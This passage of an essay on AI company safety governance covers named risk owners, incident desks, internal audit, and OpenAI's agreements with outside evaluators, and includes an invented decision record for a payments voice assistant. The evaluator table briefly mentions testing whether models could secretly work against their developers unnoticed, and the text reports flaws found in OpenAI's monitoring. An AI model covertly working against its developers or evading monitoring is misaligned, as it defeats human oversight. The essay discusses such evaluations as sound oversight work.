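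The deadline also applies to reviewers. If a reviewer has not answered in two days, the file goes to the next level without her answer, so she can't block a launch by leaving it in her inbox.

### One desk for warnings

OpenAI's teams each had part of the warning before the Hugging Face breach. A single incident desk would receive every security alert, user complaint, message from outsiders and report of odd model behaviour. Its staff would need the power to call in any team and a standing instruction to ask whether anyone has seen something similar.

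Collecting reports is easier than making use of them. NASA's shuttle databases were so cumbersome that only trained users could search them effectively. One included foam strikes only if NASA had formally classed them as anomalies during a flight, so it understated how often foam came off. The desk should therefore accept reports that nobody has classified yet, and someone has to read them. An employee who notices an agent using an unfamiliar message board shouldn't have to decide whether it is a safety problem, a security problem or a bug before reporting it.

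Most reports will be trivial, and desk staff who treat them all as urgent will exhaust the engineers they call. The staff will also sometimes dismiss a real warning. That risk already exists when warnings are scattered, but with a desk, at least one person can connect the second report with the first.

### Closing a team

Before a company closes a review team, the executive who ordered the closure should list every duty the team performs and get a named person to accept each one in writing. The list should cover open cases, standing objections and informal duties, such as being the person an engineering group always calls. This approach borrows from British banks' responsibilities maps.

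NASA discovered that signatures are not enough. In October 2002, it predicted that Boeing's move of some shuttle work from California to Houston would increase risk, because few experienced engineers were willing to relocate. NASA had a transition plan, but carried it out incompletely and trained the replacements unevenly.

Columbia's last mission was the first on which the Houston engineers ran this type of damage analysis without help from a more experienced team in California. The foam that struck the shuttle was 400 times larger than the objects their model had been designed for. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, neither the engineers nor their managers asked the California team for help.

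The company should have each replacement complete at least one real review while a member of the old team watches, and keep the old team available for questions for some months afterwards. This means paying two people to do one job for a while. But if the company can't find anyone able to take over a duty, it will find out while it can still postpone closing the old team.

### The page the owner signs

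This invented decision record shows how one owner could have dealt with the voice assistant's combined risk. It fits on a page.

| Entry | What the record contains |
|---|---|
| Release | Voice assistant that can move money, for all customers |
| Risk owner | Head of consumer payments, by name |
| Limit | 5% chance of a serious failure in the first year |
| Risk as submitted | Speech recognition 2%, language model 2%, identity check 2%, payment tool 2%. Combined: 7.8% |
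| First decision, 3 March | Refused. The total is over the limit, and nobody has tested how the parts work together |
| Change | Every transfer waits an hour. The customer sees the payee and amount on her phone and can cancel |
| Evidence | In a trial, staff cancelled half of the wrong transfers, whichever part had caused them |
| New risk | 1% for each part, at most 4% together. Faults between parts: 0.5%. Total: at most 4.5% |
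| Dissent | The identity-check reviewer objects that staff in the trial were expecting errors. If customers catch only a third, the four parts could add up to 5.3% |
| Answer | The team repeated the trial with staff who had no warning. They again caught half. The reviewer still thinks customers will be less alert than staff |
| Second decision, 24 March | Approved by the owner. The chief risk officer overruled the reviewer in writing |
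| Conditions | Approval lapses if anyone removes the delay, replaces one of the four parts, or finds that customers catch fewer than 45% of wrong transfers |

The reduction works because the delay affects all four parts. If it catches half of each part's serious failures, each 2% becomes 1%. Assuming that the parts fail independently, the chance of at least one serious failure is

1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.039, or 3.9%.

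The total is at most 4 × 1%, or 4%, which it reaches if no two parts ever fail together. Adding 0.5% for faults between the parts gives 4.5%.

The 45% in the conditions comes from the same arithmetic. If customers catch 45% of wrong transfers, each part contributes 1.1%, and the four together contribute at most 4.4%. Adding the 0.5% between parts brings the total to 4.9%, just inside the limit.

If the reviewer turns out to be right, an investigator will find her name, her reason, the figure that would have changed the decision and the name of the person who overruled her. The condition also requires someone to keep measuring how many errors customers catch, so the company may find out that she was right before an investigator does.

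Leaders of the Navy's reactor programme encourage minority opinions, and when there are none, management has to examine the matter critically itself. An AI company could similarly require an owner who leaves the dissent entry blank to write down whom she asked and what she asked them.

### Auditing the arrangement

All of these arrangements can decay without anyone deciding to abandon them. In the three lines model, internal audit is responsible for noticing when that happens. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) explains that directors need internal audit because most of them work part-time and depend on executives for information. A chief risk officer can tell them how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit, who reports to the board, can tell them how far to trust that estimate.

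Auditors could attend launch meetings, interview staff and read the decision records to check whether people are treating safety review as a formality. Schuett also suggests that internal audit could be a contact point for whistleblowers. An embedded reviewer could then reach the directors without going through her product manager or the risk department.

Large technology companies already have internal auditors, who would need to learn about AI. In his earlier paper, Schuett found that smaller laboratories usually had none and suggested they give at least one person the job.

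In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) judge that auditing models directly is expensive, disrupts releases and produces findings that quickly go out of date. They say that auditing release approvals, escalation and the power to override controls is cheaper and causes little delay. They expect these findings to stay valid for longer because governance structures change infrequently. That stability looks doubtful at a company like OpenAI, which has reorganised its safety teams several times since 2024, so a reorganisation should trigger its own audit.

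The model faces serious objections. Critics cited by Schuett consider it bureaucratic and costly, and some say that internal auditors intervene too late or side with the managers they should check. He concedes that senior management can capture an audit department, and that the department's value depends on how able its individual auditors are. The evidence for the model is thin. In one survey of 37 heads of internal audit at German multinationals, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units, but this doesn't show that accidents fell.

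Only the owner can accept a risk on the company's behalf, though the reviewer can object and the auditor can report. The criticism that three lines leave nobody in charge is therefore weaker here.

### Outside evaluators at OpenAI

Some of the model's critics have proposed a fourth line of regulators and external auditors. AI companies have begun to try something similar. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as an employee, and on 12 September Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four research organisations.

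The table follows a comparison of their terms by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), except for METR's publication terms, which are the general ones in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

| Evaluator | Task | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour, approved staff | Two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
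| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model saved during the run, records of its behaviour, monitoring records | Its findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's tests of how trained models behave | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, some researchers | Its findings, except results about models used only inside OpenAI |
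| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models during training, to find and fix faults | Model internals | Some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

These terms improve in some respects on those of earlier evaluations, since Apollo may now explain how redactions affect its conclusions. In June, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post on its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In a pilot that summer, METR and Redwood Research gave OpenAI a 61-page report but published only a broad summary, and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

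Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily, but says that evaluators get nothing like an employee's access. The engagements are short, at four months for Apollo and six weeks for Transluce. Evaluators can't read employees' Slack messages, and OpenAI limits who they can interview. He also thinks Goodfire's work looks much like ordinary contracting.

The limits on interviews could keep outsiders from hearing the employees they most need to hear from. According to Boise State Public Radio, if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before speaking substantively with them. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment"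 doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. Some caution is reasonable, because an evaluator could take trade secrets to a competitor, and a company learning to admit outsiders may want to start small. But Altman promised much more in September, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's announcement did not mention that promise.

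His most important criticism for sign-off is that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. They may discover that a model misbehaves without learning who knew about it and approved the model anyway. Transluce comes closest, with a follow-up planned for early 2027 that should cover how test results affect release decisions. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for third-party audits, would include a company's safety decision-making from the start. OpenAI could do this with little effort by giving one evaluator its decision records and a list of every stop, and letting the evaluator choose whom to interview about them.

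### Objections from product teams

The arrangement will slow some releases, as any useful stop authority must, and product managers will complain. But most disputes need not take long. Under the deadlines above, even a dispute that goes to the chief executive takes four working days, or six days if a weekend falls in the middle. For a developer that releases a major model every 110 days, the interval that Gomez and colleagues cite, six days is about 5% of the time between releases.

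The voice assistant lost three weeks because the owner didn't see the combined figure until the end. If she had given each team a share of the 5% at the start, they might have built the one-hour delay into the first design.

At Meta's scale, the company can't take all these steps and sign a page for every change. Small changes can go through automated checks, as long as a named person answers for the rule defining which changes are small.

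The more worrying objection is that the arrangement could become form-filling that satisfies every requirement on paper and protects nobody. When Columbia was lost, the shuttle programme had 3,233 waivers for parts whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill its crew. NASA had left more than a third of them unreviewed for ten years. TSB's managers signed almost identical statements before the bank's computer migration failed.

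A one-page limit and approvals that expire both help. An auditor can also pick a few records and ask each owner, without warning, to explain the main objection and why she rejected it. An owner who can't probably didn't read what she signed.

Naming an owner may also encourage engineers to leave safety to her, as the engineers Widder and Nafus interviewed left harm for the next person to deal with. The record should therefore name who made each estimate and who accepted the total. If the speech team reports 2% when its tests showed 6%, the team lead answers for the false figure, and the owner answers only if she had reason to doubt it.

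This gives each team a practical reason to look beyond its own part, though it won't make an indifferent engineer care about the whole product. A fault between speech recognition and payments can now stop the launch for all four teams.
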